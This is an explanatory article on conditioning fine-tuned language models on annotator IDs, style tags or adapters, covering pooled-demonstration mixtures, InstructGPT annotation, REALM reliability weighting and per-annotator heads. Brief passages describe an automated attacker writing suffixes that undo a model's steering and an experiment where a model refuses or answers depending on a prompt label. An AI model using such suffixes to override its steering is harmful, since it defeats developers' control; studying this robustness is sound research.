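# Conditioning fine-tuned language models on annotator identity, style tags or control codes

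## What pooling does to demonstrations that differ

Conditioning a language model means attaching a signal to each training example that marks what kind of example it is, so that the same signal can later call up that kind of answer. The examples here are demonstrations, which are answers to prompts that human annotators write for the model to imitate. Annotators write differently. One writes a formal paragraph where another writes two chatty lines, and one declines a question about drug doses that another answers in full.

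The standard practice is to pool demonstrations, training on all of them together without recording who wrote what. Conditioning keeps part of that record, as an arbitrary identifier for each annotator (an annotator ID), a short tag such as "formal", a plain-language description of a persona, or a separate set of weights for each manner of answering. Whether any of these is useful depends on how pooling affects the differences between demonstrations, which can be worked out exactly for an idealised model.

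### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text and then continue the training on demonstrations, a stage that goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt x and a demonstration y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT lowers the cross-entropy loss:

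loss(x, y) = − Σₜ log₂ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave probability 1/2 adds one bit to the loss, and a token it gave probability 1/8 adds three. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all demonstrations, and the formula for that loss does not include which annotator wrote each one.

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which started from GPT-3, are an example of this. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates partly on how often they ranked answers as the researchers did, and partly on how well they wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts. Annotators wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) training set, and OpenAI's customers submitted the rest. After SFT, annotators ranked model outputs,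 and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which outputs annotators prefer. They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward.

Some differences between annotators disappeared before training began. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room, all of which would make people work more alike. Even so, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3 ± 1.3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, reports that its annotators agreed on about 72% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between two outputs.

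Discussion resolves some of that disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion seems unable to resolve all of it, since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. All these studies, though, measured how people judge finished outputs. Two annotators can agree on which of two answers is better and still write very different answers, so a figure of 73% is at best indirect evidence about demonstrations.

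Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average annotator's preference is always the right target. When text disproportionately affects a minority group, for example, they thought the judgment of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. They named models that "can be conditioned on the preferences of certain groups" as one path forward. They also wanted the set of requests a model refuses to be configurable at the time of use, since applications differ in risk.

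### The mixture a pooled model learns

Write p(y | x, a) for the probability that annotator a, faced with prompt x, writes answer y. Write p(a | x) for the probability that prompt x went to annotator a. A demonstration in the pool then has probability

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a model with enough capacity and data learns this mixture. Training this way can be justified statistically. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), which deals with labels rather than written answers, points out that training on one randomly chosen annotator's label per item gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over all annotators, and that the resulting model needs no annotator information at inference. Pooled SFT with one demonstration per prompt has the same form, provided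 that prompts are assigned to annotators at random. If a nurse on the team writes all the medical answers, p(a | x) is 1 for her on medical prompts, and the pooled model answers those prompts in her style.

Sampling from a language model trained on a formal annotator and a casual one produces some formal answers and some casual ones, rather than half-formal ones. If one annotator writes 50 words and the other writes 250, the mixture puts its probability near those two lengths, with little in between. Squared-error regression would instead predict the average, 150 words. An answer that neither annotator would ever write has probability zero in the mixture, because it has probability zero in every term of the sum.

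How does a model that chooses one token at a time keep to one manner? Let s stand for the prompt plus whatever part of the answer already exists. The mixture formula then becomes

p(next token | s) = Σₐ p(a | s) · p(next token | s, a)

The weight p(a | s) changes as the answer grows. If the formal and casual annotators start out equally likely, and each sentence is three times as likely to have come from the formal one, the odds in the formal annotator's favor are 3 to 1 after one sentence, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. The formal annotator then has 96% of the weight. The style of the opening words is therefore nearly random, and the later words follow that style.

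In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to pretraining, with Wikipedia and Reddit in place of the annotators. They worry that whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of the source, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. Similarly, any text in s that resembles one annotator's work more than another's can shift a pooled assistant's estimate toward that annotator, including an opening that a developer has written on the model's behalf.

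Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a model on pooled demonstrations from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carries the label "Distribution: A" and refuses when it carries "Distribution: B"; Bob does the reverse. Each reply opens with the character's name, which shows which character the model has drawn. The researchers made 1,500 transcripts, half from each character, using 375 questions, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on all of them together. The original model never introduced itself as either character. After fine-tuning, it opened as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time. When the researchers supplied the opening "I am Alice", the model answered on A and refused on B. When they supplied Bob's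 opening, it refused on A and answered on B.

That result shows a real network following the mixture formula, but under easy conditions, because the first three words fully identify the source and the characters never vary. Real annotators overlap a great deal, and it is much harder to identify them from their first words.

### Where inconsistency does arise

Even if an ideal pooled model keeps to one manner within an answer, users will notice the mixture elsewhere, most plainly between conversations. The model samples a manner anew in each conversation, so the same question may get a careful refusal one day and a breezy answer the next. Further training on the same pool would not remove this variation, because it is present in the data.

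Whether a model should keep the same style throughout a conversation depends on how the developers collected their data. If one annotator wrote all the assistant's turns in each training conversation, the earlier turns are evidence about the later ones, and an ideal model keeps the same style. If different people wrote different turns, an ideal model learns that the style of one reply is a poor guide to the next. The example chat prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' paper are transcripts that break off where the assistant's next line should begin, so an annotator who completes one is continuing from replies that someone else wrote. If the annotator writes in their usual way instead of matching the transcript's tone, the model learns to change style between turns.

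Real models also fall short of the ideal. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first. They continued because more passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. That was probably right for quality, but the finished SFT model predicted new demonstrations less well than it could have, so the mixture formula describes it only roughly. A model that estimates p(a | s) badly could begin an answer in one manner and slide into another.

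The sampling method can also distort the mixture. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which raises each token's probability to a power and so favours the likelier tokens. With two possible openings at 55% and 45%, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 60% and 40%, and a temperature of 0 gives the likelier opening every time. Barzdukas and colleagues encountered this by accident when they measured accuracy at temperature 0 and it did not change as the near-even split between Alice and Bob implied it should. They attribute this to temperature 0 magnifying small imbalances in the mixture, and preliminary runs at temperature 1 gave the expected figures. A pooled model at temperature 0 may thus answer a given question the same way every time, even if 45% of its annotators answered it differently.

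Later training can also make a model stop using one manner altogether. After SFT, Barzdukas and colleagues applied RL only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model then almost always began its responses as Alice. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B, although the questions under both labels were identical. Training on B instead reversed the result. The pattern also held for other small models, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and when the characters differed in reasoning language rather than name.

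The mathematical account treats the manners as fixed and lets RL change only their weights. If manner i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ, the score that determines its weight grows at a rate of wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Manners that earn less than the best eventually vanish. If two manners tie for best, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead, because the growth rate also depends on wᵢ. A slight majority among annotators can therefore turn into near-unanimity, even when both manners earn the same reward. The fixed manners are an idealisation, and Alice and Bob are far more sharply separated than any two contractors. Still, a developer who pools demonstrations and then runs RL has no particular reason to expect the original proportions to survive.

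### What the signal is worth

Take two annotators who contribute equally and who face the same borderline medical question. The cautious one refuses 90% of the time and the forthcoming one refuses 10% of the time. Consider only whether the answer is a refusal. The pooled refusal rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Entropy measures the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. For a refusal rate q it is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The pooled model has q = 0.5, which gives 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. For either annotator alone the entropy is about 0.47 bits, so knowing which annotator to imitate removes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

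If the pooled model is asked the question in two separate conversations, the chance that it refuses once and answers once is 50%. Conditioning on either annotator lowers that chance to 18%. Within a single conversation, the pooled model can partly infer the annotator from earlier turns. A refusal in the first turn came from the cautious annotator with probability 0.9, so if the model learned from its training data that one person writes a whole conversation, it will refuse a second, similar question 82% of the time. If it learned that authors change from turn to turn, the chance of a second refusal stays at 50%. These percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

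The general result replaces the refusal with the whole answer Y, and the two annotators with any number of them, A:

gain = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A) = I(Y; A | X)

H is the entropy that remains once the quantities after the bar are known, and I is the mutual information between answer and annotator for a given prompt. Castillo and colleagues prove the result for features that software computes from the upcoming text during pretraining. Their proof also applies to annotator identity, because the algebra does not depend on where the signal comes from. A model's expected loss is the sum of an unavoidable entropy and a penalty for wrong probabilities. Adding the signal changes the lowest reachable loss from the entropy given the context alone to the entropy given both context and signal. The difference is the mutual information, which is never negative.

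Conditioning on annotator ID gains nothing exactly when the answer and the annotator are independent given the prompt. This happens when annotators do not differ systematically, even if each one's answers vary from day to day. It also happens on medical prompts if one nurse answers all of them, because the prompt already identifies her.

With 40 annotators, knowing who wrote an answer provides at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, of information, so it can't reduce the average loss per answer by more than that. The InstructGPT demonstrations for annotator-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, which limits the reduction to about 0.14 bits per token. Most of it would fall on the first few tokens, before the text has made the annotator's style clear. A developer who watches only the average training loss could easily miss a difference that decides whether a user gets an answer.

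The published figures for InstructGPT don't directly show how large the gain was. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. This small gap suggests that the groups had similar preferences. But each group averages over several people, which hides individual habits, and the experiment measured how annotators judge responses, not how they write them. The researchers' classification of the SFT prompts also suggests a small gain for refusals, since only 0.9% of the training prompts contained sensitive content. Differences over what to refuse could therefore have shown up in few places, though differences in tone and length could have shown up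 nearly everywhere.

Any such gain measures how well a model predicts what a particular annotator would write, and a well-predicted answer may still be a bad one. The gain also requires somebody to supply the signal. Castillo and colleagues note that when a model has to guess the signal from the context, the guess adds no information, so the loss cannot fall below the minimum possible without the signal. The signal still offers control in that case, because someone who knows which kind of answer they want can set it.

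### Where a signal can enter

Developers can put the signal in several places, and the choice determines what training has to store and who controls the result.

| Place | What training adds | How someone selects a manner later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A tag, an ID or a persona description beside the user's question | Write the same words in the prompt |
| System message | The same kind of text, in an opening message that the developer controls | Set the message once for an application |
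| First answer token | A special token at the head of each demonstration, for instance one that marks a refusal | Force the token, or change how readily the model produces it |
| Embedding | A learned list of numbers for each annotator, which the model combines with its internal representation of the text | Look up that annotator's numbers |
| Head | A separate output layer for each annotator on top of a shared model | Read the output of that layer |
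| Adapter | A small set of added weights for each manner, while the main model stays fixed | Load that set of weights |

Text signals, such as the short tags used by CTRL and SteerLM, are the easiest to add because they don't change the network's architecture. A persona description may have some effect even without further training, since it also draws on what the model learned in pretraining. With an arbitrary annotator ID, the model needs training or examples in the prompt to connect the ID with a person's habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a setting in which the model receives an annotator's ID but nothing about that annotator's past work, and treats the result as the model's default behaviour rather than true conditioning.

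Steering signals written as text share a channel with the rest of the input, so other text can counteract them. Castillo and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a separate channel that the main text cannot alter, then used an automated attacker to write suffixes that would undo the steering. Steering through the separate channel kept 92% of its measured strength, while plain instructions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, kept 26%. Because the two models also differ in many other ways, the comparison shows that text instructions are vulnerable but not how much a separate channel reduces that vulnerability.

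The extreme form of separate weights is a whole model for each annotator. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* comes close to this in one of its two training schemes, where each model in a group trains only on the items that one annotator labelled. This preserves the annotator's habits, but it requires a record of who labelled each item, and some models may have far fewer training examples than others. Heads and adapters reduce this problem by sharing most of the network.

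A record of who wrote what can be used to choose which annotator a model should imitate or to judge how reliable each annotator is. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, the model receives a question and an annotator's ID and must produce the label and explanation that annotator would give. Every annotator is a legitimate target. *REALM* (2026) instead assumes a single best prediction and treats each annotator's label as a mixture of that prediction and a random guess, with more weight on the guess for less expert annotators. It estimates expertise from identities alone, without anyone marking labels as good or bad.

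For the medical question, a developer who wants to select a manner keeps both annotators and offers caution as a setting, while one who wants to judge reliability has to decide which annotator is closer to the right answer and discount the other. The refusal rates of 90% and 10% could reflect a difference in either manner or reliability, and the demonstrations alone don't show which.

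## The case for pooling: one policy, with unreliable annotators weighted down

If the annotator who answers the medical question does so because they didn't notice that the answer is dangerous, a developer has no use for a setting that imitates them. It would be better to train a single policy, meaning one rule for how the model responds to each prompt, on everyone's work and give the mistakes less weight. The general argument for pooling is that many differences between annotators are mistakes, a product needs one consistent voice, and clear guidelines can settle disagreements before anyone writes a demonstration.

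### How many differences are mistakes

One way to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference is to ask the person who made the choice. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons anonymously, including their own. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 (about 15%) lost the support of everyone who had given them. Removing these raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much disagreement remained, with 749 labels left, or 1.5 per item, though this number is higher than usual because the researchers chose items from a set known for disagreement.

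Mistakes seem to explain a similar minority of disagreements about chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two datasets over which of two responses was better. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, while length contributed to 38% and 44%. (A disagreement could have several causes.) These people judged answers rather than writing them, but writers also differ in length and format, and there's no obvious reason more of those differences would be mistakes.

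### Whether one voice makes a better model

A developer might want to remove harmless differences too. The best evidence for this comes from *SCAR*, in which Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on different sets of answers to the same prompts. People wrote the first set. A chat model produced the second by rewriting the human answers to make their form more uniform while keeping their content. The chat model wrote the third set from scratch.

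GPT-4 gave the same average correctness score, 3.70, to human answers to programming questions and to GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. Yet the coding model CodeLlama-7B solved 29.8% of test problems on the first attempt after training on the rewrites, and only 26.6% after training on the originals. After training on GPT-3.5's own answers, it solved 31.0%.

The more consistent answers all came from language models, though, and may have helped for another reason, such as being easier for another language model to learn. The results on open-ended questions make this worry more serious. GPT-4 rated answers from Llama 2 13B as less helpful than the human ones (3.29 against 3.86), but a model trained on them won 6.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, while one trained on the human answers won 1.9%. The judge was itself a chat model and may have favored text that resembled its own. A cleaner test would have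 human editors rewrite human demonstrations in one house style. Even a positive result wouldn't settle whether to train on one style or tag several, since the examples under each tag could also be consistent.

### Settling disagreements in the guidelines

A developer who wants a model to apply one view can ask annotators to apply that view when they label the data. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation, and the guidelines spell out the view. A social media company needs it to train a model that enforces its content policy. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views and records the variety, which a researcher needs to study how beliefs about hate speech differ. Röttger and colleagues think either can be right, but they object to not choosing, because the resulting data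 neither captures a range of beliefs in a usable form nor reflects one belief consistently.

They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20, all labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
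| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling people to apply criteria did not reduce disagreement by itself, but the detailed guidelines did. This supports the view that developers can remove much disagreement before training. Detailed guidelines also make the remaining disagreements useful, since each one points to either an annotator who misapplied a rule or a rule that needs work. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further and has annotators record the guideline behind each label.

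High agreement shows that people followed the rules, but the rules could still be bad. Choosing between two labels also leaves far less room for variation than writing an answer. A guideline can specify which drug questions to refuse, but it would need to be very long to fix the tone, depth and length of every permitted answer.

OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour is long but still leaves room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that force a choice between two values, then selected those on which five OpenAI models differed sharply. Three judge models, including o3, which was also among the five tested, read the specification and voted on whether each response complied. In 17.9% of the sampled cases, all five responses passed despite their differences.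 The judges also agreed only moderately about what the specification required (kappa of 0.42). The prompts were designed to be hard, so ordinary requests should cause fewer problems.

### Combining several answers

When annotators still disagree despite the guidelines, a developer can collect several labels for each item and combine them. Majority vote, which takes the most common label, works well when most annotators are accurate, but it gives a careless annotator's vote as much weight as a careful one's.

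The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 weights the votes. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each true label. Nobody knows the true labels, so the method alternates between estimating them from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from those labels, until both settle. Suppose one annotator who is right 95% of the time says "yes" and two who are right 60% of the time say "no". If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "yes" is

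(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.89

Majority vote would have chosen "no". The multiplication is valid under the model's assumption that annotators' responses are independent once the true label is known, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out.

Demonstration datasets usually have only one answer per prompt. Majority voting would simply return that answer, and Dawid-Skene could not estimate who is reliable, because it relies on comparing people's labels on shared items. Collecting more answers would not fully solve the problem, because two people almost never write the same paragraph. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for exact matches by measuring the distance between answers, so that similar translations count as partly agreeing. They still need several answers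 per item, and they warn against combining answers at all when many different ones are equally valid.

There are also good reasons to collect only one label per example. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that for a fixed budget it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples repeatedly, provided that annotators are good enough. The paper's method estimates each annotator's quality from how often they disagree with the model being trained, so it doesn't need several annotators to label the same example.

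### How REALM learns whom to trust

*REALM* builds that idea into the fine-tuning of a language model. It applies to tasks with a fixed set of K possible labels. If the model gives a label probability p, the method assumes that annotator i will choose it with probability

bᵢ · p + (1 − bᵢ) / K

where bᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that training learns for each annotator. At b = 1 the annotator's labels follow the model's prediction, and at b = 0 they are random guesses. With two labels and p = 0.8, an annotator with b = 0.9 chooses that label with probability 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. For b = 0.1 the probability is 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53, barely better than a coin flip.

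Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, adjusting the model and every b together. Differentiating shows how the method discounts a label. Ordinary SFT pushes the model toward whatever label it sees, and here the push is multiplied by

w = b · p / (b · p + (1 − b) / K)

The weight w is the probability that the label reflects the shared prediction and not a guess. In the example above, w is 0.94 for the annotator with b = 0.9 and 0.15 for the one with b = 0.1. If they choose the label to which the model assigns p = 0.2, the weights fall to 0.78 and 0.04. So a trusted annotator can still correct the model, while an untrusted one who contradicts it has almost no effect.

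The same derivative shows that b rises when the model gives the annotator's label a probability above 1/K and falls when the probability is below 1/K. Trust in an annotator therefore depends on how well they agree with a model that the annotators are training, so the method needs either a model that starts out roughly right or annotators whose errors aren't correlated. After training, the developer discards the b values and keeps one model that needs no annotator information.

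### How well it works

The researchers tested the method on Flan-T5, a Google language model, with 80, 250 and 780 million parameters. They used the two larger sizes for four datasets with real crowd labels, and built each training pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. The table gives test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model.

| Dataset | Plain SFT, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Majority vote, all labels | Dawid-Skene, all labels | REALM, all labels |
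|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 63.7% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| SentPolarity (film reviews) | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

On the first three datasets, *REALM* reports an average gain of 2.9 points over the strongest applicable alternative, across both model sizes. The gain averages 4.2 points with one label per item, where plain SFT is the only alternative, and 1.6 points when all labels are available. The 4.2-point figure is more relevant to demonstrations. Both figures probably overstate the gain for an ordinary team of annotators, because the researchers deliberately left out annotators of middling reliability.

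They also simulated annotators on five multiple-choice benchmarks, varying how often each was right and what kind of mistakes they made. The method beat plain SFT in 152 of 162 configurations. Of the 135 that involved a single task, 99 showed a statistically significant gain and 4 a significant loss.

The gain depended heavily on the mix of annotators. With the largest model and evenly spread errors, it averaged 17.3 points when one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, but 3.3 points when two of the three were right 90% of the time. On PIQA, a two-option benchmark about everyday physical tasks, random guessing would be right half the time, so the 10% annotators were worse than random, although the paper calls them near-random. Because most of the labels in the first mix were wrong, plain SFT learned the wrong answers and scored 26.3%, while REALM scored 76.5%.

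The labels alone can't explain that recovery, since the two bad annotators usually agreed with each other. Flan-T5 probably already tended toward the right answers, and so gave more weight to the good annotator. A test of how fast b should change fits this explanation. With the 250-million-parameter model, accuracy on PIQA was 65.7% when b could change quickly and 40.9% when it changed so slowly that the model learned the errors first.

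### When both answers are good

GoEmotions served as a control because its 82 trained raters were of similar quality. REALM scored within half a point of the best alternative there, as it should if there are no bad annotators to discount. The raters still disagreed a great deal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a low kappa of 0.27 for their agreement. A single reliability score for each rater captured nothing useful about this disagreement.

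When reliability scores do differ between annotators, the difference may reflect minority views. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tried several scoring methods on two datasets with known spammers, people who had answered without doing the task properly. The methods often removed annotators who merely disagreed, and removing more than about 5% of annotators pulled the average label away from the genuine annotators' average. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of guessing at random, which none of REALM's simulated annotators did. On a dataset where most comments are harmless, someone who always clicks "harmless" would usually agree with the model and could earn a high b.

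Open-ended answers pose a more basic problem because they have no fixed K, and the researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't cover them. Treating every possible text as a label wouldn't help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁷⁸ possible 38-token answers, nearly all gibberish, so anyone who writes a sentence would look like an expert compared with someone choosing among them at random. The method would need a realistic model of careless answers that distinguishes them from brief or informal ones.

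In the medical example, suppose the labels are fixed as "refuse" and "answer", and both annotators have reasonable views, with refusal rates of 90% and 10% as before. Plain pooling predicts refusal half the time, with a loss of 1 bit per label. REALM can achieve a lower loss by fitting the cautious annotator's labels. If the model always refuses and that annotator's b is 0.8, the formula gives exactly the 90% rate, with a loss of 0.47 bits per label. The forthcoming annotator's b drops to zero and their labels have a loss of 1 bit each, so the average is 0.73. The average is the same if the model always answers and the cautious annotator is treated as the guesser. The training labels don't favor either solution, so the outcome would probably depend on whether the model was more likely to refuse or answer before fine-tuning.

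## The case for keeping identity: annotator IDs, embeddings and separate heads

A model given the annotator's ID with each example can match the refusal rates of both the cautious and the forthcoming annotator, without treating either as a guesser. This lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits per label, compared with 0.73 for REALM's best solution.

When annotators disagree on subjective questions, their disagreement often reflects differences between them. Labeling each answer with an arbitrary annotator ID preserves this information without requiring anyone to identify those differences. To tag answers as "cautious", a developer must first notice that caution varies and then judge every answer for it. Recording that annotator 7 wrote an answer takes no judgment, and the model can learn whatever distinguishes annotator 7, including habits that have no name.

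Discarding identities can also make labels less consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase. If most of one post's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the other's don't, majority vote marks one post as hate speech and the other as harmless. Each annotator may have been consistent, but the labels contradict each other because different people labeled each post. A model without IDs can only treat that contradiction as noise.

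Nearly all the evidence on keeping annotator identities comes from models that predict labels, such as whether a post is hateful, rather than models that write answers. The designs could also work for demonstrations, but the gains may differ in size.

### A separate output layer for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three designs based on BERT, a Google language model that turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. The ensemble trains a complete copy of BERT for each annotator, using only that annotator's labels. The multi-label model uses one BERT for all annotators and adds a single layer with one output per annotator. The multi-task model also uses one BERT, but gives each annotator a separate head, a small output layer that turns the 768 numbers into probabilities for "yes" and "no".

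Most annotators never see most posts, so the shared models have to cope with missing labels. They do this by leaving those labels out of the loss. Let mᵢⱼ be 1 if annotator j labelled post i and 0 otherwise. The loss for the post is then

loss(xᵢ) = − Σⱼ mᵢⱼ log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, j)

If annotators 2, 5 and 11 labelled a post, training on it updates only their three heads and the shared BERT. Each head therefore learns from one annotator's labels, and BERT learns from all the annotators' labels.

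The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | F1 against the majority vote | F1 against each annotator's own labels |
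|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority votes | 57.3 | Not reported |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 |

To compare with majority-vote training, the researchers took a vote over all 18 predicted labels. Separate heads scored 2.2 points higher, but it's hard to attribute this gain to the heads. The multi-label and multi-task models can represent exactly the same predictions for a yes-or-no label, because two probabilities that sum to 1 contain no more information than one. Yet their scores differ by 2.6 points, presumably because of details of training, and such details could also explain the 2.2-point gain.

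Predicting the majority vote is also an odd test of a model built to preserve differences, since that is what a pooled model is trained to do. The scores against each annotator's own labels are more relevant. They measure how well the heads imitate individuals, but without the same scores for a model trained on majority votes, we can't tell how much better the heads do this than a model that ignores identity.

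Disagreement among the heads also provides a measure of uncertainty. If a fraction q of the heads predict "hateful", the variance of their predictions is q(1 − q), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the heads' vote was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a human moderator. The variance also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than two standard measures of a single model's confidence.

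That advantage doesn't seem to require identities. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model without separate annotator heads to predict the amount of disagreement, and its predictions correlated with real disagreement about as well (0.47). A developer who only wants to know which questions people disagree on needs to keep the separate labels, but probably not the annotator IDs.

### A learned vector for each annotator

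Annotators can instead share every layer of the network and differ only in what goes into it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Let s be the average embedding of the words in a text, a the annotator's embedding, and c the embedding of a placeholder at the start of the text, whose final representation the model uses to choose a label. The method replaces c with

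c + α · a, where α = (Wₛ s) · (Wₐ a)

All annotators share the matrices Wₛ and Wₐ. Multiplying them out gives a single number, α, that depends on both the text and the annotator, so the same embedding can have a large effect on a text where this annotator tends to differ from others and almost none on a text where everyone agrees.

The researchers also tried an "annotation embedding". Each possible label gets its own vector, and an annotator's embedding is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave to other examples. Someone who chose "negative" 70% of the time and "neutral" 30% of the time gets 0.7 times the "negative" vector plus 0.3 times the "neutral" one. This embedding encodes how often a person uses each label, but not which texts they used it for.

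Deng and colleagues tested both on eight datasets, scoring each prediction against the individual annotator's label. The table shows accuracy with the smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Text only | With annotator embedding | With annotation embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 68.5% |
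| Humor | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
| CommitmentBank (what a text implies) | 496 | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| MultiDomain Agreement (hate speech) | 819 | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| HS-Brexit (abusive language) | 6 | 952 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| Friends QIA (indirect answers) | 3 | 1,873 | 61.8% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Pejorative (insulting words) | 3 | 724 | 67.5% | 65.4% | 65.3% |

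The large gains are all on datasets with many annotators, but the amount of disagreement probably matters more than the number of people. In Friends QIA, only four of about 5,600 examples received more than one label. The mutual information between annotator and label is therefore close to zero, so an ID could add almost nothing. On Pejorative, where annotators also agreed closely, the embeddings lowered performance by about two points.

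In the sentiment dataset, which has 1,481 annotators, guessing each annotator's most frequent label without using the text was right 49.5% of the time. BERT, given the text but not the annotator's identity, was right 47.1% of the time. Much of the gain from embeddings must therefore come from learning that some people usually choose "negative" and others "neutral". This difference between people is real, but simple enough that a developer could have described it in a few words.

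When the researchers plotted the annotation embeddings for this dataset, the annotators fell into clusters with different typical demographics, although the model had received no demographic information. This supports the claim that an ID can record a difference between annotators that no one has yet identified. However, these embeddings contain only label frequencies, so people in the same cluster use the labels at similar rates but may have quite different reasons for choosing them.

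The method needs a learned embedding. Writing the annotator's ID into the text as an ordinary string usually lowered accuracy, and embeddings didn't help with annotators who weren't in the training data.

### Choosing whose answer to give

After training, someone has to decide whose answer the model gives. On the medical question, selecting the cautious annotator's head gives a refusal rate of 90%, and selecting the other gives 10%. Averaging the two gives 50%, the same as the pooled model. Keeping identities therefore changes what users see only if someone weights the annotators differently from the pool. The pool weights annotators by how many examples they supplied, so even equal weights are a change if one annotator supplied most of them.

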